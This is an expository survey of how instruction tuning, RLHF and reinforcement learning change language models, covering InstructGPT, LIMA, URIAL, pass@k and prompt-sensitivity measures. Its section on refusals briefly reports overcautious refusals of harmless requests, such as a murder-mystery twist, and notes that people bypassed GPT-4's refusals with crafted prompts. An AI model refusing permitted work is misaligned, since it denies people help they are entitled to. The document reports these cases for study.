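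First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on these with its usual objective of predicting the next token. The contractors had to write many of the first prompts themselves, because few customers sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score *r* that agreed with the rankings. For a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂ to the same prompt *x*, its loss is

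−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of one point means that the reward model expects people to prefer the first response about 73% of the time.

Third, the model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(P(*y* | *x*) / P₁(*y* | *x*)),

where P₁ is the probability under the model from the first stage. The second term is a penalty, with strength β, for moving far from that model. Without it, training could find odd responses that the reward model overrates. The main version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several academic tests.

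Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. One French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed.

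A more useful comparison gave GPT-3 a few-shot prefix to get it to follow instructions. To find the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and they used the one with the highest reward model score. With this prefix, GPT-3 lost less often, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points).

By a rough calculation, the prefix closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. If quality lies on a single scale, as the reward model assumes, a preference rate *p* corresponds to a lead of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The prefix therefore cut InstructGPT's lead from 1.73 points (a preference rate of 85%) to 0.90 points (71%). A tester in 2022 who gave GPT-3 plain instructions would have attributed the whole gap to the model, even though an hour of prompt writing could have halved it.

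Prompting might have closed more than half of the gap, since the contest was short and every request got the same prefix. A tester working on a single task could have used examples of that task. The scores also measure contractors' preferences rather than accuracy. Contractors rewarded responses for obeying length limits or suiting a customer assistant, as well as for being right, and any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. The remaining gap of 0.90 points therefore partly reflects manner. Ouyang and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-3 could answer a question about a piece of code in about half of its attempts, but in the attempt they printed, it wrote multiple-choice options instead.

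For users, though, tuning had a clear advantage even where a good prompt could do as well. OpenAI tuned the model once, using less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3's original training, and after that users didn't have to search for that prompt.

### Why so little training was enough

Thirteen thousand prompts are very few compared with what a base model is trained on, and later researchers needed even fewer. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on only the responses from a set of 1,030 instruction-response pairs. An LLM judge compared its responses with those of a copy trained on the complete pairs. The model trained without instructions won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would be a tie, while the original base model won 2.4%.

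The base model must therefore have learned much of the link between requests and answers during pretraining. To check, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the right response to an instruction with the probability it gave to a good response to a different instruction. The base model favoured the right response 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model, at 77.4%. But the base model's probability of writing any such response was too low.

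Three crude, handwritten rules for adjusting the base model's probabilities raised its win rate to 24.4% without any training. The rules made the text gradually more likely to end, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

Hewitt and colleagues got nearly the same result, 43.7%, with OLMo, a model whose developers had not deliberately included instructions and answers in its pretraining data. This suggests that Llama-2's result did not depend on any such data it may have seen in pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also found that models trained only on responses can follow instructions.

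Much of the link from request to answer is already in the model's weights before instruction tuning, and tuning makes the model use it by default. Whether tuning also adds new abilities is a separate question.

A tuned model also seems to handle instructions differently from examples. *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that examples in a prompt change a model's internal states as if it had trained on them. But *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions and examples mostly work through different parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. This may be one reason why examples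 still helped FLAN after tuning.

Davidson and colleagues also averaged the output of the instruction heads into a single vector for each task. Adding a vector from a tuned model to its base model's internal activity could make the base model perform the task. This fits the finding that the base model already has much of what it needs to do so.

### What the training data decides

If a base model already links requests to answers, the training data may matter mostly for the kind of response it teaches. Ouyang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. On customers' requests, these models did only about as well as GPT-3 with the contest prefix, and worse than the model trained on 13,000 prompts with human responses. About 57% of customers' requests asked for original writing or ideas, and only about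 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, which are what academic datasets mostly contain. The test favoured data that came from customers, but a developer who cares about customers would accept that bias, and for this purpose the kind of examples mattered more in this test than the number.

The training data does not have to cover every kind of request, however. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on poems and their titles, and it still wrote recipes and biographies when asked, winning 22.9% of comparisons with the fully tuned model. Training on maths problems gave a similar win rate of 23.7%, but training on chess games gave only 2.1%, no better than the base model. Some kinds of text are therefore too different from ordinary answers to help.

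*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions? (2023)* raises a further doubt about what models learn from the instructions themselves. When researchers cut the task descriptions down to a list of possible answers, or removed them entirely for tasks with free-form answers, tuning worked almost as well. Misleading examples also did little harm when there were at most 50 training items per task. These results appear to conflict with FLAN's large gain from natural instructions, though both may hold because the two studies used different models and tests. Still, the improvement from tuning does not by itself prove that a model has learned to read instructions closely.

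Developers no longer rely only on hand-written instruction collections. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that used 4.3 million templates to turn pretraining documents into about 1.08 billion instructions, with no template producing more than 0.09% of the total. If such data becomes a normal part of pretraining, new base models may need much less prompting than GPT-3 did, and they will be harder to distinguish from tuned models.

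### Noisy instructions and different loss weights

Two studies from 2025 changed standard instruction tuning to see whether models would depend less on exact wording. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) damaged the training instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, removing common words such as "the", or adding spelling mistakes, but left the responses intact. The results below are the percentages of correct answers from a Llama-3.1 model with 70 billion weights on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

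| Training | MMLU, normal | MMLU, all noisy | BBH, normal | BBH, all noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 75.8 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.1 |
| Normal instructions | 78.1 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 70.1 |
| All noisy instructions | 78.6 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 70.8 |

Training on noisy instructions did almost no harm and helped a little. Noise in the test instructions lowered the model's MMLU score by 6.7 points after normal training and by 5.8 points after noisy training, so the method removed only a small part of the problem. Smaller models gained less consistently. The test prompts also contained solved examples, which could show the model what to do even when the instruction was garbled, so they are a weak test of whether it can handle a badly worded request without examples. The study's results on school mathematics are harder to interpret, because the same model, after normal training, scored 13.7%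 when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy but 47.5% when all of them were.

Chatterjee and colleagues changed the objective instead. The standard loss ignores the prompt tokens and counts every response token in full. They gave the two groups separate weights, λₚ and λᵣ:

*L* = −(1/*N*) [λₚ Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ log P(response tokens)],

where each token's probability depends on the tokens before it and *N* counts the tokens whose weight is not zero. Setting λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1 gives the standard loss. They tried 35 combinations on each of five base models and three datasets, 525 models in all. The best combination beat the standard loss by 6.55% on average in relative terms, with gains from 0.45% to 20.25%. It usually had a low to moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate to high weight on the response.

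Those gains are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 35 results on the same tests they used to report the improvement. They stress that the standard loss never came first in the 15 settings, but luck alone could explain this, since one option out of 35 would be expected to come first less than once in 15 tries. A somewhat fairer comparison came after they trained the models further on preferences between responses. Models that had started with the best weights then led those that had started with the standard loss by 2.44%. No single pair of weights worked best everywhere, so a developer would have to search again for each new model.

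They also measured how sensitive each model was to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format that left the meaning alone. Models tuned with the standard loss were often more sensitive than the base models they came from, and for Llama-3-8B this happened with all three datasets. Lowering the loss weight on response tokens consistently reduced the sensitivity, though moderate weights gave the best balance with performance. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the results suggest that a model can learn to answer plain requests while becoming more dependent on how people phrase them.

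## Did tuning add abilities, uncover them or hide them?

When a tuned model passes a test its base model fails, tuning may have taught it something new or only made it use what it had already learned. Tuning can also lower a model's score on tasks the base model did well. Testers need to know which has happened, because people with little data or computing power can often bring out an ability a model already has, while adding a missing one usually takes more.

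The capability C(*M*, *B*), the best score any method within a budget *B* can get from a model *M*, helps distinguish whether tuning added an ability, uncovered it or hid it. Here *B* covers prompts, examples and repeated attempts but not fine-tuning. If it included fine-tuning, the budget would allow turning the original model into the tuned one, so no ability gained through tuning could count as new.

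| What tuning did | Score on a plain request | Best score within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Added an ability | Rises | Rises |
| Uncovered an ability | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Hid an ability | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Erased an ability | Falls | Falls |

The same round of tuning can add some abilities, uncover others and hide others. Uncovering is the easiest to demonstrate, because it only takes one prompt that makes the base model perform as well as the tuned one. Showing that tuning added an ability is harder, because someone might still find a better prompt for the base model.

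### A thousand training examples, or three in the prompt

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that tuning uncovers abilities. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small training set should be enough. The team trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, many of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning.

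Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments, training on better responses and more varied prompts improved the quality of the model's answers, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

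The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of comparisons. Many of the prompts asked for things like advice or stories, where style matters a lot. The results show that 1,000 examples can teach a model to converse well, but they are weak evidence about how well it solves problems with right and wrong answers.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a tuned model, answer 1,000 questions. At each position they gave its base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. It ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

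This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continued an answer that the tuned model had begun. The remaining 7.8% of tokens is also about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a single "not" can make an answer wrong. Testing what the base model can do by itself is more informative.

Lin and colleagues tested that with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing three solved examples in a polished style and a description of how an assistant should behave. LLM judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The base version of Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above Meta's tuned version at 4.67. Mistral-7b with URIAL also beat its tuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44, but Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored slightly below its tuned version. Lin and colleagues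 note that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

Tuned models did better in a wider comparison, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). The comparison used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and an LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
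|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt matched tuning only on the first answer, and only for the two models that had also appeared in the original study. It did worse on follow-up questions partly because none of its examples included one. Using three examples with follow-ups raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the second answer from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

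Adding examples raised the MT-Bench score for the first answer up to about 10 to 30 examples, after which scores levelled off. Choosing the extra examples by their effect on the score raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. The true gap is probably a little wider, because the examples were chosen using the MT-Bench questions themselves.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of examples that they put in prompts, which is a fairer comparison than one against a company's full post-training. On first answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did about equally well with prompting and training when given up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, training needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompts, which used 20 to 30. On follow-ups, training was clearly better for both models, although neither the prompts nor the training data contained any follow-ups.

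The uncovering account is therefore mostly right about the style of a single answer. The one-point gap in GPT-4's first answers might reflect an added ability, or a better prompt might close it, since the comparison tried only one prompt on GPT-4's base model.

### GPT-4 before and after tuning

Preference scores reflect style as well as ability, so exams are a better test of ability. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the tuned version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

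The prompts included solved questions with explanations, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, so the base model got much of the help that tuning would otherwise provide. This is the right way to compare the two versions' best scores, but a comparison using the questions alone might have given very different results. An average can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and choosing among four answers is very different from carrying out a project.

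Tuning made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. GPT-4's base version scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned version scored much better. Tuning could have raised the score without teaching the model more facts. A base model tends to repeat popular mistakes because people often write them, and training it to prefer true answers could correct this. OpenAI also notes that it did not check whether the tuning data contained questions from the test.

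### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Comparing scores before and after tuning cannot by itself show whether tuning elicited an ability or taught it. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can both score 0% before tuning and 90% after. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information the model had to take in during tuning.

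They explain the measure through two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that an answer with probability *P* costs −log₂ *P* bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. Over *n* examples the total cost is

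MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's weights just before example *i*. MDL is short for minimum description length. If *L* is the average cost of answers to new questions after all training, then the excess description length is

EDL = MDL − *n* × *L*.

The first term measures how unlikely the answers were under the model while it was learning, and the second measures how unlikely *n* new answers would be under it afterwards. The difference is the information the model took from its examples and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, the difference is about zero even if the model memorises them all, because memorising them doesn't help it predict new ones.

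One of the toy models in the paper shows why eliciting an ability can take so little information. Suppose a language model can already respond to a word in eight ways, such as giving its opposite, its plural or its French translation. Each way gives a different response, and the model assigns each a probability of 1/8. The first training example pairs "hot" with "cold", and encoding that answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After training on this example, the model always gives the opposite, so later answers take 0 bits. Therefore EDL = 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 bits. Further examples add nothing to the total, so the EDL per example is 3/*n* bits after *n* examples.

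Now suppose the model must learn 100 unrelated facts, each with eight equally likely answers, and that it learns a fact from one example. Each training example and test question covers one fact chosen at random. The first example's answer also takes 3 bits to encode, but it prepares the model for only one question in 100, so the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer falls from 3 to 2.97. The EDL is 0.03 bits. After *n* examples, the chance that the model hasn't seen a given fact is 0.99ⁿ, which gives the right-hand column below.

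| Training examples | EDL per example, eliciting one of eight known tasks | EDL per example, teaching 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

Both models eventually answer nearly everything, but the first took in 3 bits and the second about 300. Their curves also differ. EDL per example falls from the start when training elicits an ability, but rises at first when training teaches one, because each new fact makes the earlier ones more useful for answering the test.

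Donoway and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights followed these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand, in a different notation, cut the information it needed for a multiplication task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure works as intended, because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

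Both curves fall past about 200 training examples, so a tester who tried only large training sets could mistake teaching for eliciting. A model may also learn the answer format first, which can make the curve dip before it rises, so Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer tokens. Because EDL depends on the training method and their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, the analysis doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, where the question is most disputed.

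### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This can greatly raise scores in mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

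They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In practice, researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* right ones and compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* include a right one.

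In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, pass@*k* | After reinforcement learning, pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this crossing of scores repeatedly in tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models scored higher with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

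A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new solutions, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

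By contrast, a model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, scored above its base model however many attempts the two were given. Post-training can therefore add abilities, at least when the training data demonstrates them. The evidence comes mainly from one distilled model with 7 billion weights.

Pass@*k* with a large *k* is an odd measure of what someone can do with a model, because a user who gets one right answer in 128 attempts still needs a way to identify it. A programmer can do that with good tests, but a person asking for medical advice has no such check. Whether reinforcement learning added an ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts the user can check. These models became less useful to someone who can check 128 attempts and much more useful to someone who reads only the first answer.

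Long tasks make the objection stronger. Suppose a job takes 20 consecutive steps and a base model gets each step right 20% of the time. It completes the job about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the job 36% of the time. The base model could sometimes do each step, but the ability to do the whole job is new for practical purposes. Yue and colleagues tested models on problems that each required writing a single solution, and they suggest that training over many turns of interaction might produce abilities the base model lacks.

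The models they tested were also small compared with those of the leading developers, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer could outperform the base model. The dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side in its title, for training that follows a curriculum.

### Badly tested base models

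How much training seems to improve first attempts also depends on how well researchers test the model beforehand. Yue and colleagues gave base models no solved examples so that the prompt would be the same before and after training. They note that base models tested this way often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This barely weakens their main argument, because better prompts would presumably have helped the base models, which already outperformed the trained models at large *k*. But it means the gain at *k* = 1 partly reflects better formatting.

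Suppose a base model reasons correctly on 40% of problems but puts its answer where the scoring program can find it only 60% of the time. If these are independent, it scores 24%. Training that fixes the format completely and raises correct reasoning to 45% appears to add 21 points. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the base model might have scored 40%, so the gain would have been only 5 points.

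Sampling settings can distort a comparison in the same way. When Zhao and colleagues always took the most likely token and discouraged repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers in MT-Bench with no examples in the prompt. The URIAL prompt raised that only to 7.00. The tuned version scored about the same under every setting they tried, so poor settings would have lowered only the base model's score and exaggerated the benefit of tuning.

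### Lambert's account of post-training

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then make large gains through aerodynamics and other changes. His team raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone.

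Lambert accepts some of the intuition behind LIMA but thinks its lesson is wrong. He says a few thousand examples can change a model's style and its score on chat tests but do less for harder abilities. He considers the effects of post-training far from superficial, because reinforcement learning can turn a base model into one that writes long chains of reasoning and scores higher on many tests.

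Lambert also describes the main counterargument, that post-training teaches specific skills. In the OpenMathInstruct 2 project, math scores kept improving as the training set grew to 14.3 million instructions. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems later did much better. He concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

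The reply is persuasive about efficiency, since millions of examples are a poor way to teach something that a few thousand problems can bring out. But we would also expect an early gain followed by a long, slow one if training first elicited an ability and then taught its harder parts. Lambert's definition of post-training also includes the high-quality text that developers use near the end of pretraining, which could easily contain new knowledge. And Formula 1 teams improve their cars partly by fitting new parts, so the analogy doesn't clearly favour elicitation.

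### How a chat format hid chess

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. Nearly all of them played terribly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) recounts that the exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. A year earlier, people had estimated its rating at about 1800, the level of a strong club player.

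This model continues text rather than taking turns in a chat. If the prompt is a game record, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", the natural continuation is a plausible next move. A chat model receives the same moves inside a user's message and has to reply as an assistant, and probably few chess games in its pretraining data looked like that.

Instruction tuning is not always enough to spoil a model's chess, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays well and *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes it as instruction-tuned. Dynomight listed harm from instruction tuning as one possible explanation for the gap between models, along with more chess games in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's training data, differences in architecture, and competition between kinds of training data.

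A week later Dynomight had a better explanation, which was mainly that turning the game into a chat greatly lowers the quality of the moves (Willison, 2024, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*). Willison also reports that after a lot of work on the prompt, GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as the older model. GPT-4o had most of the skill all along, and a tester who relied on an ordinary chat prompt would have missed it.

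The experiment shows this only for GPT-4o. Other developers' models may have played badly because they were trained on fewer good games. OpenAI researchers have said that GPT-4's training data included games filtered for players rated above 1800. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the case shows how a format can hide a skill, but not how well current models play chess.

### Lost scores, lost calibration and refusals

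Some tuning has lowered scores so much that it appears to have erased abilities. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which tuning Llama-13b on one instruction dataset cut its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3, and tuning it on another cut its BBH score from 36.9 to 2.8. The BBH score probably fell so far because the tuned model stopped giving answers in the form the test expected. Many BBH questions offer only a few possible answers, so a model that had forgotten everything but still guessed in the right format would score well above 2.8. The MMLU drop is harder to explain this way, and some of it may be real forgetting.

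Tuning also worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI found that the base version was highly calibrated on a set of MMLU questions and the tuned version much less so. The tuned version did just as well on exams, so it had lost little of its ability to answer questions, but its probabilities had become a much worse guide to which answers to trust. Researchers who rely on a model's probabilities to judge what it has learned may therefore learn less from a tuned model than from its base version.

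Developers hide other abilities on purpose. When an expert asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical, it gave the steps, but the release version declined. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. People could still get around the refusals with specially written prompts, so the training had not removed the abilities.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a scoring program that marks every refusal as wrong would give a model that refuses often a low score, however much it knew. Testers can find out how much of a low score is due to refusals by running the same questions on a helpful-only version of the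 model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

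## How is prompt sensitivity measured?

GPT-4o played chess badly in one format and well in another, and swapping two example reviews cut GPT-3's accuracy from 88.5% to chance. To measure how much wording usually matters, beyond striking cases like these, researchers ask a model the same questions in many ways and summarize the differences as a number. The same model can look stable by one measure and sensitive by another, because studies change different parts of the prompt and record different things about the response.

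### What researchers change and what they record

A tester can vary at least five parts of a prompt while trying to keep its meaning:

| Part of the prompt | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Question: … Answer: … | QUESTION: … ANSWER: … |
| Instruction | Write a word that excludes the letter "e". | Write a word that lacks the letter "e". |
| Solved examples | A positive review, then a negative one | The same reviews in the opposite order, or two others |
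| Answer labels | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Question | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | At room temperature, which metal is a liquid? |

A company can choose its layout, instruction, examples and labels once and keep the ones that work, but sensitivity to question wording is harder to avoid because customers write the questions.

Researchers then record the model's accuracy on the whole test, its answer to each question, the probability it assigns to an answer, or the ranking of several models. Changing the prompt can change individual answers without affecting overall accuracy, or shift the probabilities without changing any answers.

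### Spread, standard deviation and rank correlation

Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ be a model's accuracy under *n* templates, and *Ā* their mean. The two simplest measures are

spread = max *A*ᵢ − min *A*ᵢ

standard deviation = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*A*ᵢ − *Ā*)²].

To see whether two templates rank models alike, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. With *K* models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ₖ² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)),

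where *d*ₖ is the difference between model *k*'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, average ρ over all pairs of templates to get one figure for a test.

Here are three invented models under four templates, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Mean | Spread | Standard deviation |
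|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 4 | 1.4 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 78 | 62 | 70 | 20 | 9.1 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 75 | 55 | 65 | 20 | 7.1 |

B and C have the same spread, but C has the smaller standard deviation because two of its scores equal its mean. Template 1 ranks the models B, A, C, and Template 2 ranks them A, C, B. The ranks differ by 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 6/24 = −0.5. The average ρ over all six pairs of templates is −0.08, so one template's ranking is almost useless for predicting another's. A tester who used only Template 1 would have reported that B won by 10 points.

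Spread depends only on the best and worst templates, and it tends to grow as testers try more of them, so spreads from studies with different numbers of templates are not comparable. Chance also widens the spread. If a model is right half the time with every template, and a tester tries 200 templates, each on its own random 100 questions, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 27 points. Using the same questions for every template removes much of this noise, but not the randomness in the model's own sampling.

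*ReJump* (2025) handles that randomness by dividing the standard deviation across prompts by the standard deviation across repeated runs of one prompt. A ratio near 1 means rewording changed the result no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The paper used only three prompts and three runs, too few for a precise ratio, but the same comparison would improve most studies of prompt sensitivity.

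### A search for the best and worst layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure in this literature, a gap of 76 percentage points from changing only the layout of prompts that contained solved examples. Its grammar generates layouts by varying the separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering. The words stay the same, so it is hard to argue that the meaning changed.

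The study covered LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The 76-point gap was the largest for LLaMA-2-13B. The average spread across tasks and several models was about 10 points, and the median spread with ten random layouts per task was 7.5 points. In a more ordinary example, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy on one task from 61.4% to 71.4%.

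Ten layouts can easily miss the best and the worst. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Trying hundreds of layouts on every question is expensive, so they built a search program, FormatSpread, that treats each layout like a slot machine with an unknown payout:

1. For each layout, the program keeps a probability distribution over its likely accuracy, based on the results so far.
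2. It draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the layout with the highest draw.
3. It tests that layout on a small batch of new questions and updates its distribution.
4. After spending half the budget this way, it spends the other half looking for the lowest accuracy.

The program tests promising layouts more often but still tries uncertain ones. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 layouts, testing every layout on every question would take 800,000 answers. The program came within 2 points of the true spread with 5% of that number.

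With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, a mean of 11.0 and a maximum of 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1, a mean of 22.1 and a maximum of 87.6, which is higher than the widely cited 76. The two models were scored with different methods, so their results are not directly comparable. For both models, the maximum was at least five times the median, so quoting the maximum alone greatly exaggerates the usual effect of changing the layout.

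Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so luck explains few of them. Testers also could not improve a layout step by step. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected by chance.

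### How rewording changes rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instruction instead of the layout. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases, and a person removed the incorrect ones, about 10% on one benchmark and 16% on another. The study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances.

Small edits to a prompt could change accuracy a lot, and in opposite directions for related models. In instructions to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46, so neither word worked better for both models.

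To measure agreement between whole rankings, they used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every template ranks the models alike and 0 when the rankings don't agree at all. If *Rₖ* is the sum of model *k*'s places under *m* templates and *R̄* is the average of those sums, then

*W* = 12 Σ (*Rₖ* − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*K*³ − *K*)).

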